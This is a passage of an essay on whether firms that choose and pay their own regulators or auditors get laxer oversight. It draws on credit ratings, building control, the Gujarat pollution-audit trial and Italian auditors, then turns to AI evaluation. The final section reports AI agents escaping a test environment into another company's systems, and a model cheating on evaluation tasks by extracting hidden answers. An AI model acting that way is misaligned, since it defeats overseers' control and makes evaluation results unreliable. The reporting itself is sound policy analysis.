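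The ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was high. S&P divides borrowers into "investment grade" and riskier "speculative grade". In one version of the analysis, speculative borrowers were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. Ratings that separate safe borrowers from risky ones less well are worse for investors in any case, whereas higher ratings alone, like the Swedish pass rates, might only mean that earlier standards were too harsh.

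Becker and Milbourn considered several other explanations. They checked whether Fitch had grown where borrowing was booming, and found that its share was unrelated to growth in debt or to profits. They also checked whether defaults had become harder to predict in the industries Fitch entered, and found that company accounts predicted them there just as well as elsewhere. Finally, they used Fitch's position in 1995 to forecast its later share in each industry, so that later events could not influence the measure.

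The models of ratings shopping described earlier do not explain these results well. S&P and Moody's rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, so issuers were not replacing them with Fitch. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an established agency could expect from a good name, which corresponds to a lower V in the honesty condition. But Moody's annual revenue rose from $457 million to $2,259 million between 1997 and 2007. If Becker and Milbourn are right, competition must have made a good name worth less than it would otherwise have been, even as the business grew.

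The main weakness of the evidence is still that Fitch did not enter industries at random. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings* (2015) re-examined the relationship between Fitch's share and ratings with this problem in mind. The Chilean results are less vulnerable to it because a ministry decided which towns got a new station. The ratings study also measured only the inspectors, so it shows that ratings became less informative but not whether borrowers took more risks as a result.

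A rival can also make established agencies stricter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after gains by DBRS, a smaller agency that appears to have been relatively lenient. The established agencies may have wanted to stand apart from a lenient newcomer, as the makers of good climbing ropes did when they chose the strict laboratory. The study also found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

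### Food audits and the peanut plant

Supermarkets and food brands often require their suppliers to pass a private safety audit, and the supplier commonly picks and pays the auditor. The best-known failure of this system involved the Peanut Corporation of America. In 2008 and 2009, peanut products from its plant in Blakely, Georgia, caused a salmonella outbreak that made more than 700 people ill, and health officials linked nine deaths to it. The company had paid AIB International to audit the plant in 2008, and the auditor rated it "superior". Kellogg, which used the plant's peanut paste in its crackers, had relied on such audits.

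The people who ate the products had no part in choosing the auditor. The company went bankrupt in 2009, and its former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, was sentenced to 28 years in prison in 2015. But these penalties came only after the outbreak had exposed conditions at the plant, while a favorable audit helped the company sell peanuts straight away.

The case documents a bad audit, but it does not show that competition between auditors caused it. The auditor may have been careless or badly trained rather than afraid of losing a client. The company also shipped products that had tested positive for salmonella and gave customers false test certificates, so a stricter auditor might have missed the contamination too.

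Nestlé sent its own inspectors to the same supplier's Blakely plant in 2002 and decided not to buy from it. Nestlé had a brand to protect and would have had to recall any contaminated products, so it had good reason to pay for a demanding inspection. Kellogg had similar reasons but relied on an auditor that the supplier was paying. The two inspections were six years apart, so they are not a controlled test, but they suggest that a buyer who stands to lose from bad food gets a stricter inspection by hiring the inspector itself.

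Strictness also depends on things other than who pays. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that government inspectors visiting a Florida restaurant for the first time reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. This is a raw comparison, so some of the gap may reflect which restaurants got a new inspector. Still, it suggests that familiarity can make inspectors more lenient even when the restaurant neither chose nor paid them. Private auditors who keep the same clients for years have the same familiarity and could also lose a fee by being strict, so changing auditors regularly might make audits stricter.

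Inspectors' reports also depend on how much the result matters to the business. The economist Makofske studied an inspection programme that gave businesses letter grades. Inspectors left out many violations when reporting them was likely to affect the grade, in some cases between 31% and 90% of them. Publishing grades helps customers choose clean kitchens, but it also makes an honest report more damaging to the business and so harder for an inspector to write.

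## Tax-funded regulators that nobody can leave

Fear of losing a client cannot explain why Florida's government inspectors reported fewer violations at restaurants they had visited before. A law that takes away a firm's choice of regulator removes that fear but may leave other causes of bad regulation in place. If the critics are right, it may also leave the firm with no reason to do careful work.

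### What a captive firm still has to lose

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a calculation, in which the offender weighs the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A firm deciding whether to pay for safety can make a similar calculation. Call the cost of taking care K. If the firm is careless, the regulator catches it with probability q and imposes a penalty F. The firm can also expect to pay damages, H, to people it injures, and to lose sales, S, when customers find out. It takes care when

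q × F + H + S ≥ K

The firm's choice of regulator affects the condition only through how well the regulator finds faults (q) and how firmly it punishes them (F). The maker of climbing ropes is a partial exception, because buyers who reward it for choosing a strict laboratory raise S. The table uses invented numbers, with care costing 10 and a penalty of 50.

| Firm and regulator | q × F | H + S | Total | Does the firm take care? |
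|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive firm, capable regulator | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | 2 | 17 | Yes |
| Captive firm, neglected regulator | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | No |
| Firm that picked a lax regulator | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | No |
| Captive firm, neglected regulator, alert customers | 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 | 9 | 11.5 | Yes |

A firm that cannot leave a neglected regulator is just as careless as a firm that chose a lax one. So if being unable to leave harms a firm's work, it does so mainly by making the regulator worse.

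There is some evidence from US banks that q is what matters. Agarwal and colleagues found that state banks held more capital when the rotation brought them a federal examiner. Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied an unexpected cut in the Federal Reserve's off-site surveillance, which supervisors do without visiting the bank. Banks that received less of it did more "earnings management", which means adjusting the accounts to flatter or smooth their profits, even though their regulator had not changed.

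Those banks also lost value, with their Tobin's Q falling by 1% and the market value of their shares falling by 7% relative to book value. Bisetti attributes this to supervisors doing some of the monitoring that shareholders would otherwise have to do. Managers may benefit from lighter supervision even though it hurts shareholders.

### What a tax-funded regulator has to lose

In the earlier honesty condition, a tax-funded agency has no client fees at stake, so it loses nothing by being strict. But its other income, V, is also safe, because after a scandal the firms it oversees still have nowhere else to go and taxpayers still pay its staff. It risks only d × L, the chance of exposure multiplied by whatever penalty politicians, courts or the public impose. This applies to workplace inspectors and to the government bodies that test AI models.

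The same protection applies when an agency is slow or incompetent. A private inspector who takes a year to visit a boiler will lose the customer to a faster competitor, but a public agency that takes a year keeps the same budget while the applicant bears the losses from the delay.

Officials in that position may do whatever causes them the least trouble. In bank supervision, that usually means leaving the bank alone. Henderson and Tung, in *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance*, argue that regulators knew or should have known of many of the problems that led to the financial crisis, and that examiners' incentives encouraged weak inspection and delay. They would pay examiners partly by results, measured by the market prices of a bank's debt and shares, with a bonus for taking over a failing bank at the right time. When an agency must approve a drug or a tower block in advance, the safest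 course for officials is often to withhold approval, because a disaster in an approved building makes headlines and the refusal of a safe one does not.

An agency with compulsory fees and no rivals is a middle case, because it still loses income when a firm closes. Suppose a firm pays 10 and has a one-in-twenty chance of closing if the agency refuses it. Refusal then costs the agency 0.5 on average, compared with 8 for the boiler inspector whose clients could easily find a laxer rival. If a wrongful approval has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, a penalty worth 5 is enough to deter it. If the firm pays 100, the penalty has to be worth 50.

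An agency that oversees a few very large firms is therefore more vulnerable than one with thousands of small payers, and a tight budget makes each fee matter more. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) examines the connection between money and incentives in US bank supervision. Fees are not the only influence, since leniency among state examiners was also linked to local unemployment. A fee per application also does little to reduce delay, because the agency collects it however long the answer takes.

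### Discipline without rivals

A legislature can punish a badly performing agency by cutting its budget, but the cut also lowers q, which harms the people the agency protects. Extra money avoids that problem but can reward failure. Neglect may be more common than either, because voters notice little of what a well-run inspectorate does. Complaints about the transferred investment advisers, for example, rose most where the state regulator had the fewest resources. An underfunded agency looks like proof that public regulators are incompetent, when it might mostly need a proper budget.

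Legislators can also question officials, rewrite the law or abolish the agency, as Congress abolished the thrift regulator. They mostly act after a disaster, and some want leniency for employers in their districts. Courts can overturn an unlawful decision, but judges seldom decide whether an inspector was competent. A firm may also hesitate to sue its only regulator because it will need that regulator's approval for its next project. A legal deadline helps little if the agency faces no consequences for missing it.

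Regulated firms have the most voice, because they deal with the agency constantly and can afford lawyers to write their complaints. Officials who hear mostly from these firms may come to see things their way, which is known as capture. In *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023) report that nearly one in three US banks has a board member who has worked for a bank regulator or advised one. Regulators disciplined these banks less, and the banks shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net. Lim and colleagues think the connections biased regulators in the banks' favour, and doubt that the banks traded favours or learned from their directors how to evade the rules. US banks can switch regulators, so being able to choose a regulator evidently does not prevent capture.

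Comparing a monopoly with others like it can put pressure on it even if nobody leaves. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed "yardstick competition" for local monopolies, in which the authorities base the price each one may charge on the costs of the others. For example, suppose five water companies each spend 100 per household, and one cuts its cost to 90. Its own price stays at 100, the average cost of the other four, so it keeps the 10 it saved. The other four may now charge only 97.5 and will lose money until they cut their costs too, even though no household has changed its supplier.

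This method suits regulators in one way, because hundreds of councils or dozens of states often do the same job under similar rules. But the quality of an inspection is much harder to measure than the cost of water, and a ranking by cost or speed alone would reward the agencies that inspect least. England has nearly 250 council building departments enforcing the same national regulations. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which advised the government on reforming them, found their performance data inconsistent and difficult to compare. It wanted no more than 20 measures, defined the same way everywhere.

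### Builders who chose their inspector

Those departments check building work in England for structural safety, fire protection and drainage, among other things. The Building Act 1984 allowed private firms, then called approved inspectors, to compete with them, in the hope of increasing efficiency and choice. A builder who hired a private inspector notified the council, which kept the power to enforce the rules.

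The National House Building Council (NHBC) became the first approved inspector in 1986 and had no private rivals until a register opened in 1997, after the industry complained about the NHBC's monopoly. Many builders then chose private inspectors for speed and flexibility. In 2012 and 2013 the government dropped several of the notices that builders had to give councils at key stages of the work, which gave inspectors more discretion over inspections.

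In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. The government asked the engineer Judith Hackitt to review the building rules. In *Building a Safer Future*, Hackitt (2018) thought builders' right to choose their regulator was unique in the UK, since car manufacturers and chemical plants can't choose theirs. She accepted that competition had improved the standard of service, but found that it rewarded inspectors who intervened little or read the rules generously, and discouraged inspectors from enforcing the rules against builders who might bring them more work. She concluded that "the ability for dutyholders to choose their own regulator must stop", where dutyholders are the clients, designers and contractors responsible for a building.

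Hackitt cites research by the councils' professional body showing that formal enforcement had fallen by around 75% in ten years. Private inspectors had no enforcement powers and had to hand difficult cases back to councils, so it was public regulators who were enforcing less. Councils had become reluctant to act for fear of losing business, as a private inspector might. But Hackitt also reported that magistrates often imposed tiny fines, that councils almost never recovered their full legal costs, and that the law barred prosecutions more than two years after the work ended. Her figures do not separate the effect of competition from the effects of these other deterrents.

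Grenfell complicates both sides of the argument. The tower's owner, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, was also the building control body for its refurbishment, so nobody had chosen a private inspector. The public inquiry into the fire still blamed "the introduction of commercial interests into the system", because private inspectors needed to win and keep clients and competition gave councils a similar conflict. Many builders and architects had come to see building control mainly as a source of advice. But a council that inspects its own projects has a conflict of interest even without private inspectors.

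Even inspectors who strictly applied the official guidance would have passed some unsafe walls. Apps (2025), in *Why are hundreds of existing buildings stuck waiting for approval*, criticises Hackitt for blaming unsafe buildings solely on builders who ignored the rules. The inquiry later found that some builders had followed inadequate official guidance or trusted products whose makers had misled them.

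### After the choice ended

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended developers' choice of building control body for "higher-risk" buildings, typically those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. It made a new body, the Building Safety Regulator, the only building control authority for them. Developers must pass three checkpoints, called gateways. The regulator must approve the design at Gateway 2 before work starts, and the finished building at Gateway 3 before people move in.

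The regulator soon fell far behind. It had eight weeks to decide on work to an existing high-rise, according to Johnson and Bool's *Unpacking the Building Safety Regulator reforms that aim to unlock high-rise delays*. In July 2025 the median Gateway 2 decision took 25 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* (2025). Neither developers nor people in unsafe flats could turn to another regulator. By early October 2025, Apps reports, 869 existing buildings were waiting for a decision, 271 of them for work on their cladding. Residents of one block, Skyline Chambers, had to leave in October 2023 because of fire defects, and its owner got permission to start repairs only in September 2025.

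The government responded to the delays with a package of reforms in June 2025. In December a House of Lords committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of buildings but called the approval times "unacceptable", according to *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* (Tuahene, 2025). The regulator set up a central unit for new developments and sent batches of applications to outside experts. It made more than 700 decisions in the last quarter of 2025, up from just over 200 in the first, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator triples rate of Gateway 2 decisions* (2026). It still missed its own forecast for clearing older new-build cases, making 29 decisions by late November instead of 77. In January 2026 the government made the regulator a standalone body answering to the housing ministry.

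| Twelve weeks to | Gateway 2 decisions | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2026 | 284 | 67% |
| 1 May 2026 | 323 | 71% |
| 1 November 2026 | 403 | 92% |

The first and last rows use the Building Safety Regulator's own figures, the latest from its *Building control approval application data* (2026). The middle row comes from *BSR Update* (2026) by NFRC, the roofing contractors' trade body. These rates exclude applications that never reached a decision. In the twelve weeks to 1 May, the regulator approved about 230 applications, while 298 were invalid or withdrawn. Some of the delay therefore began with applicants, and the regulator says well-prepared applications move around 50% faster.

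The rise to 92% is ambiguous, like the pass rates at vehicle test stations. Builders may have learned to submit better designs, or the regulator may have become more lenient. It has no clients to lose, but ministers want 1.5 million new homes, and political pressure can make a monopoly more lenient as well as faster. The regulator plans to publish figures on its investigations and enforcement, which would help outsiders judge whether standards have slipped.

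Speed has improved less than the approval rate. In the twelve weeks to 1 November 2026, the median decision took 20 weeks for new buildings and 32 weeks for repairs to existing ones. Repairs had taken 44 weeks a year earlier. The regulator blames old cases for the slower repair decisions and says that repair applications submitted in 2026 take 22 to 26 weeks. Still, people already living with dangerous cladding have waited longer than the developers of new towers. Specialists told Apps in 2025 that repairs were the more serious problem but received less attention.

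Gateway 3 has also caused delays. *Thousands of new homes left unoccupied due to building safety approval backlog* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that of 158 applications submitted in 2025, 55 took more than three months and one took 550 days, leaving 5,594 finished homes empty. According to Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* (2026), the regulator replied that, apart from some cases left over from the previous system, the 44 buildings still at issue were older projects with "significant safety issues". If so, some of the delay came from the regulator doing its job of checking that buildings are safe.

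The lack of a rival doesn't explain all of the delay. When the 2022 Act ended builders' choice of regulator, it also required them to get their designs approved before starting work, and it gave the job of approving them to a new agency when inspectors were scarce. The panel put the national shortage at around 2,000 inspectors, with another 1,500 due to retire by 2035. A competing regulator would have drawn on the same pool of staff. It might still have answered faster, but some builders would have used it to avoid the stricter checks.

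### The plan to end choice for other buildings

Most building work in England still falls under the old system, in which a builder can choose the council or one of around 80 private firms as regulator. The inquiry asked for an independent panel to examine this system, and the government appointed Hackitt as chair. In 2026 the panel's main conclusion was that builders should not choose their regulator. Hackitt already held that view in 2018, so the panel's conclusion does not independently confirm it. But the panel also gathered evidence from inspectors around the country and found faults in both kinds of regulator.

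Private firms sometimes underpriced work and then inspected it too little, and some may have delayed reporting a breach to protect a commercial relationship. When such a firm closes, as the Assent Group did, its unfinished projects go back to councils that have never seen them. The panel heard of house extensions that inspectors visited only at completion, when structural defects were no longer visible. It also heard an argument for the NHBC's arrangement, in which one organisation inspects a house and provides its warranty. An inspector that has to pay for defects later has a reason to find them early. Critics replied that the warranty subsidises a cheap inspection.

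Councils had the legal duty to enforce but often lacked the staff, the legal support or the willingness to take risks. Many put their building control fees into general budgets and could not match private salaries, so newly trained inspectors left within a few years. Ending choice would not fix these failings of underfunded public regulators, so the panel also proposed fewer and larger public bodies, independent of councils, that would keep the income from set fees. In the meantime, builders could state a preference for an inspector, but the public body would decide.

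The panel relied mainly on testimony because the data did not allow it to compare inspectors. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how well inspections secured compliance with the drainage rules. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026), that the government had made no specific assessment but that officials were working on one. She also said that £55 million was available to build up the workforce and that a full response to the panel would follow. According to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation* (2026), the government agrees with the panel's principles but does not expect a planned single regulator for construction to start work before 2028.

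### Private accreditors and state inspectors in US hospitals

The English figures show how quickly the regulator decides and how often it approves, but not how safe the buildings are. Research on hospitals can measure safety more directly, by counting patient deaths. A US hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must show that it meets federal standards. It can pay a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, or have a state agency survey it at public expense.

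Most studies of accreditation are favourable. A review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five reported none. No study found overall harm. The positive results on death rates came from only two schemes, the Joint Commission's and a Danish national programme. Several of these studies compared hospitals that closely met the accreditor's standards with hospitals that did not, and a well-run hospital is likely to do better on standards and survival whether or not accreditation helps. Accreditors also do some of the research. Most of the researchers behind Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, worked for the Joint Commission.

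Lam and colleagues made the more relevant comparison in the medical journal BMJ in 2018, between privately accredited hospitals and those surveyed by state agencies. They found no clear survival advantage for patients at the accredited hospitals. If hospitals needed a regulator that competed for their fees to provide good care, death rates should have been higher at the state-surveyed hospitals. The comparison is limited because hospitals choose their route, and state-surveyed hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural. State-surveyed hospitals can also hire an accreditor later, so they are less captive than a drug maker or the developer of an English tower block.

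## Taking the choice and the payment away from the audited firm

A lottery avoids the problem in the hospital comparison, where hospitals chose their own route. If chance decides which firms lose the right to pick their auditor, those firms should otherwise resemble the ones that keep it. Researchers ran such a lottery among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, then measured the factories' air and water pollution.

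### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court set up the audits in 1996 because it thought government inspections were failing. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and boiler smoke, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state agency that can close a plant or have its power cut off. Plants could not switch to another regulator, but they could choose the auditor who supplied the board with readings.

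To keep the auditors honest, the court limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the board, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the sampling.

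### The trial

The researchers worked with the board and covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants into a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts, and each affected the honesty condition, d(V + L) ≥ e × c.

| Part of the reform | Old system | New system | Effect on the auditor |
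|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | A random draw | The plant cannot dismiss the auditor, so e is 0 |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees | c does not depend on pleasing the plant |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings | d rises |
| Pay for accuracy, second year only | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy | L rises |

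Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' readings earned the most, and the average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts work only in combination. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Checks alone do little if the auditor still has to find next year's clients, because a reputation for leniency still attracts them. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

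### False reports and real emissions

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as complying.

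The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system still put 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

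About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants that had lost their choice of auditor. The difference came mainly from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. One standard deviation of biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, where the legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre.

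Few plants moved from breaking the limits to meeting them. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, because an honest audit put them at real risk of punishment by the board and made little difference to the rest. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

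A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per plant, but the cost figure leaves out the expense of running pollution equipment.

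### What the trial says about captive firms

This is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that firms lose their incentive for quality when they cannot choose their regulator. The plants that lost the choice were selected at random, and engineers whom the plants had not hired measured emissions. Emissions fell, whereas they should have risen if losing the choice had weakened the plants' reasons to behave well. In terms of the earlier condition for when a firm takes care, the reform raised q, the chance that the regulator catches a careless plant, and left the penalties, F, unchanged.

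Pollution is a favourable case for ending choice, however, because the people it harms are rarely the plant's customers, so plants had little to gain by advertising a strict auditor. Where customers reward a strict certifier, as in the climbing-rope example, ending choice might remove a useful signal of quality, and the Gujarat trial could not have detected that loss.

The trial also cannot isolate the effect of ending choice, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once and the sample was too small to test them separately. Two findings hint that the other changes mattered. The pollution reported by assigned auditors, relative to the old system, rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when pay for accuracy began. At plants that still chose and paid their own auditor, reports became more accurate if the colleges had recently rechecked that auditor's work.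 Duflo and colleagues call this second finding tentative, but it raises the possibility that frequent rechecks could achieve some of the improvement while firms keep their choice.

Rechecks were also unusually easy here, because a second engineer could sample the same pipe a few days later and compare numbers. Checking whether a bank's managers are prudent is harder. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

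The board later adopted the main idea, issuing guidelines in 2015 that required random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL is the research network to which the trial's researchers belong. India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025, also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

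### Italian mayors lose their auditors

A reform in Italy came closer to changing only who chooses the auditor. Every Italian town must have professional auditors check its budget and advise on it. Until 2012, the mayor's majority on the council picked them for three-year terms. Under a law passed in 2011, as each auditor's term ended, a computer drew the replacement at random from a list of qualified accountants. The rules on pay did not change.

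*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns whose auditors' terms happened to end early with towns still waiting for a randomly drawn auditor. Before the reform, 57% of auditors won a second term, nearly a third lived in the town they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, each figure was about 1%. Towns with a randomly drawn auditor increased their budget surplus and their debt repayments by 8 or 9%, mostly by collecting over 20% more property tax. Tax rates hardly changed, and the extra money came from a wider tax base. The gain was larger in towns with more buildings missing from the land registry, where a stricter auditor had more to find.

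Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse. They think towns had begun to report more honestly. The first digits of figures in genuine accounts follow a known pattern, with 1 the most common, and invented figures tend to depart from it. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to the pattern. Vannutelli repeated their analysis and attributed the disagreement mainly to their inclusion of five regions with special autonomy, which set their own fiscal rules.

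Both studies suggest that auditors became harder to influence, but their findings differ on whether the towns behaved better, and both rely on the towns' own accounts. The tax receipts are the best evidence that conduct improved. In Gujarat, by contrast, the researchers had the engineers' readings, so they did not have to rely on self-reported data.

### Changing the auditor at intervals

Compulsory rotation is a milder remedy. The client still picks and pays its auditor but must switch after a set number of years. Each client is then worth less to its auditor, because the fees will end anyway, and the next auditor may find what the last one overlooked. But the auditor still needs other clients, who may prefer leniency. Gujarat's old system limited auditors to three years with the same plant, and auditors still filed false reports.

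Since 2016 the European Union has required banks, insurers and large listed companies to rotate their audit firms. Board Agenda (2017) reported that the basic limit was ten years and that Poland had set five. Rotation was meant to make auditors more independent and the market less dominated by the largest firms. ECMI's *Study on the Audit Directive* found that independence had increased but competition had not. The four biggest firms kept a high share of the market, and smaller firms were less likely to bid for audits of more complicated companies.

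Evidence on whether rotation improves audit quality is mixed. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, examined a system that requires companies to change both the audit firm and the partner in charge. Changing the partner improved measures of the quality of reported earnings and of investors' confidence in them, but changing the firm as well brought no measurable improvement. They caution that changing the partner might help less if no rival firm were due to take over. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied the "key audit matters" that auditors set out in their reports on European companies and found evidence in favour of rotating firms.

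South Korea combines rotation with assignment. Under a rule in force since 2019, a company chooses its auditor for six years, and the regulator then appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim found that the appointments were associated with better financial reporting, including less smoothing of profits from year to year. Audit fees also rose. Listed companies paid an average of 125 million won in 2017 and 283 million in 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Excessive Corporate Burden"... Auditor Designation System Undergoes Overhaul After 4 Years*, though some of that increase came from a separate rule setting standard audit hours.

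Korean companies reply that their accounts had already improved in the year before the appointed auditor arrived. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports their conclusion that the prospect of being replaced made the old auditor careful, regardless of who chose the new one. The companies pay for the audits, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible, because an auditor's failures are more likely to be exposed when a new auditor will soon go through the same books.

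### Assigning the credit raters

After the 2008 crisis, the US Senate considered ending bond issuers' choice of rating agency, which many critics blamed for inflated ratings. In 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board overseen by the SEC choose the agency that gave each new complex security its first rating. HousingWire reported that supporters described the assignment as a random draw. The Dodd-Frank Act instead required the SEC to study the proposal and then set up an assignment system unless it decided that another system would serve investors better, according to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

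In a December 2012 report, the SEC's staff compared assignment with strengthening an existing programme for sharing information with agencies the issuer had not hired, and with changing how agencies are paid. They recommended a round-table discussion, according to the law firm Orrick. The following May, Franken was still pressing for his board, and by then he wanted it to direct business to the most accurate agencies (MPR News' *Franken wants board to monitor credit ratings firms* (2013)).

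Sending more work to accurate agencies gives them a reason to improve, which random assignment does not. But the accuracy of a credit rating can take years to measure. A pollution reading can be checked within days, while a thirty-year mortgage bond may look sound until the next recession. By then, the board would have been rewarding whichever agencies had been lucky for years.

Changing how rating agencies are paid is an easier reform. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings upfront, much as Bolton and colleagues recommend based on their model. Duflo and colleagues also cite the economists Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

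### What assignment costs

A random draw ignores what each auditor is good at. This mattered little in Gujarat, where most of the plants made textiles and the tests were standard. For a company whose books take months to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Italy requires auditors to have more experience to enter the draw for larger towns. According to the latest summary of Vannutelli's study, the benefits of the draw grew with the auditor's expertise, so a draw would achieve less in any field with few qualified auditors, such as the testing of advanced AI models.

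Assignment also weakens the reward for finding a better way to audit. Gujarat's trial gave audit firms plants in proportion to the number of teams they had, so a firm with an excellent method got no more work than a mediocre one of the same size. The accuracy bonus rewarded auditors for matching the engineers, who used the same techniques, so an auditor would have earned nothing extra for finding a leak that nobody was required to measure. The old market was corrupt, but in a companion paper the same researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge higher prices in it.

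An assigned auditor can also overcharge a client that cannot leave. The trial prevented this by fixing the fee and paying it from money the researchers had raised. Korean companies must pay the appointed firm themselves, and they complain that they have to accept whatever fee it asks. A permanent scheme therefore needs someone to set the fee, and if the fee is too low, auditors will go back to skipping the work.

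Whoever assigns the auditors gains power over both sides, since an official could send a friendly auditor to a favoured firm or stop giving work to an auditor who causes embarrassment. In Gujarat the research team ran the draw, and in most of Italy a local office of the interior ministry runs it by computer in a public session. Sicily later introduced a draw but let each city council conduct it, which Vannutelli considers more open to abuse. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, raises a similar worry about India's rules, finding gaps in transparency and in how they divide authority. Audited parties may also try to win back the choice, as Italy's larger towns did in December 2019, when they regained the right to appoint the head of their own audit committees during budget negotiations with the government.

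## Who picks and pays the outside evaluators of AI developers today

Factories in Gujarat had to have an auditor even before the trial took away their right to choose one, while AI developers in the United States can still operate without one. When a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, does allow outside evaluation, it usually chooses the evaluators, decides what they may see and has some control over what they publish.

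The arrangement became a public issue in 2026, after a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September President Trump presented a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The accord included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

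### What the evaluators check

Much of the outside work so far has measured dangerous capabilities by setting models tasks in hacking, biology or AI research. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR trusted neither estimate, and relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model would not allow fully automated AI research.

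A result like this is harder to recheck than Gujarat's pollution readings, because two ways of scoring the same test runs gave results that differed by a factor of more than twenty. METR published both, but a lenient evaluator could publish only the convenient one without lying. False approvals are therefore probably less likely to be exposed for AI models than for waste water.

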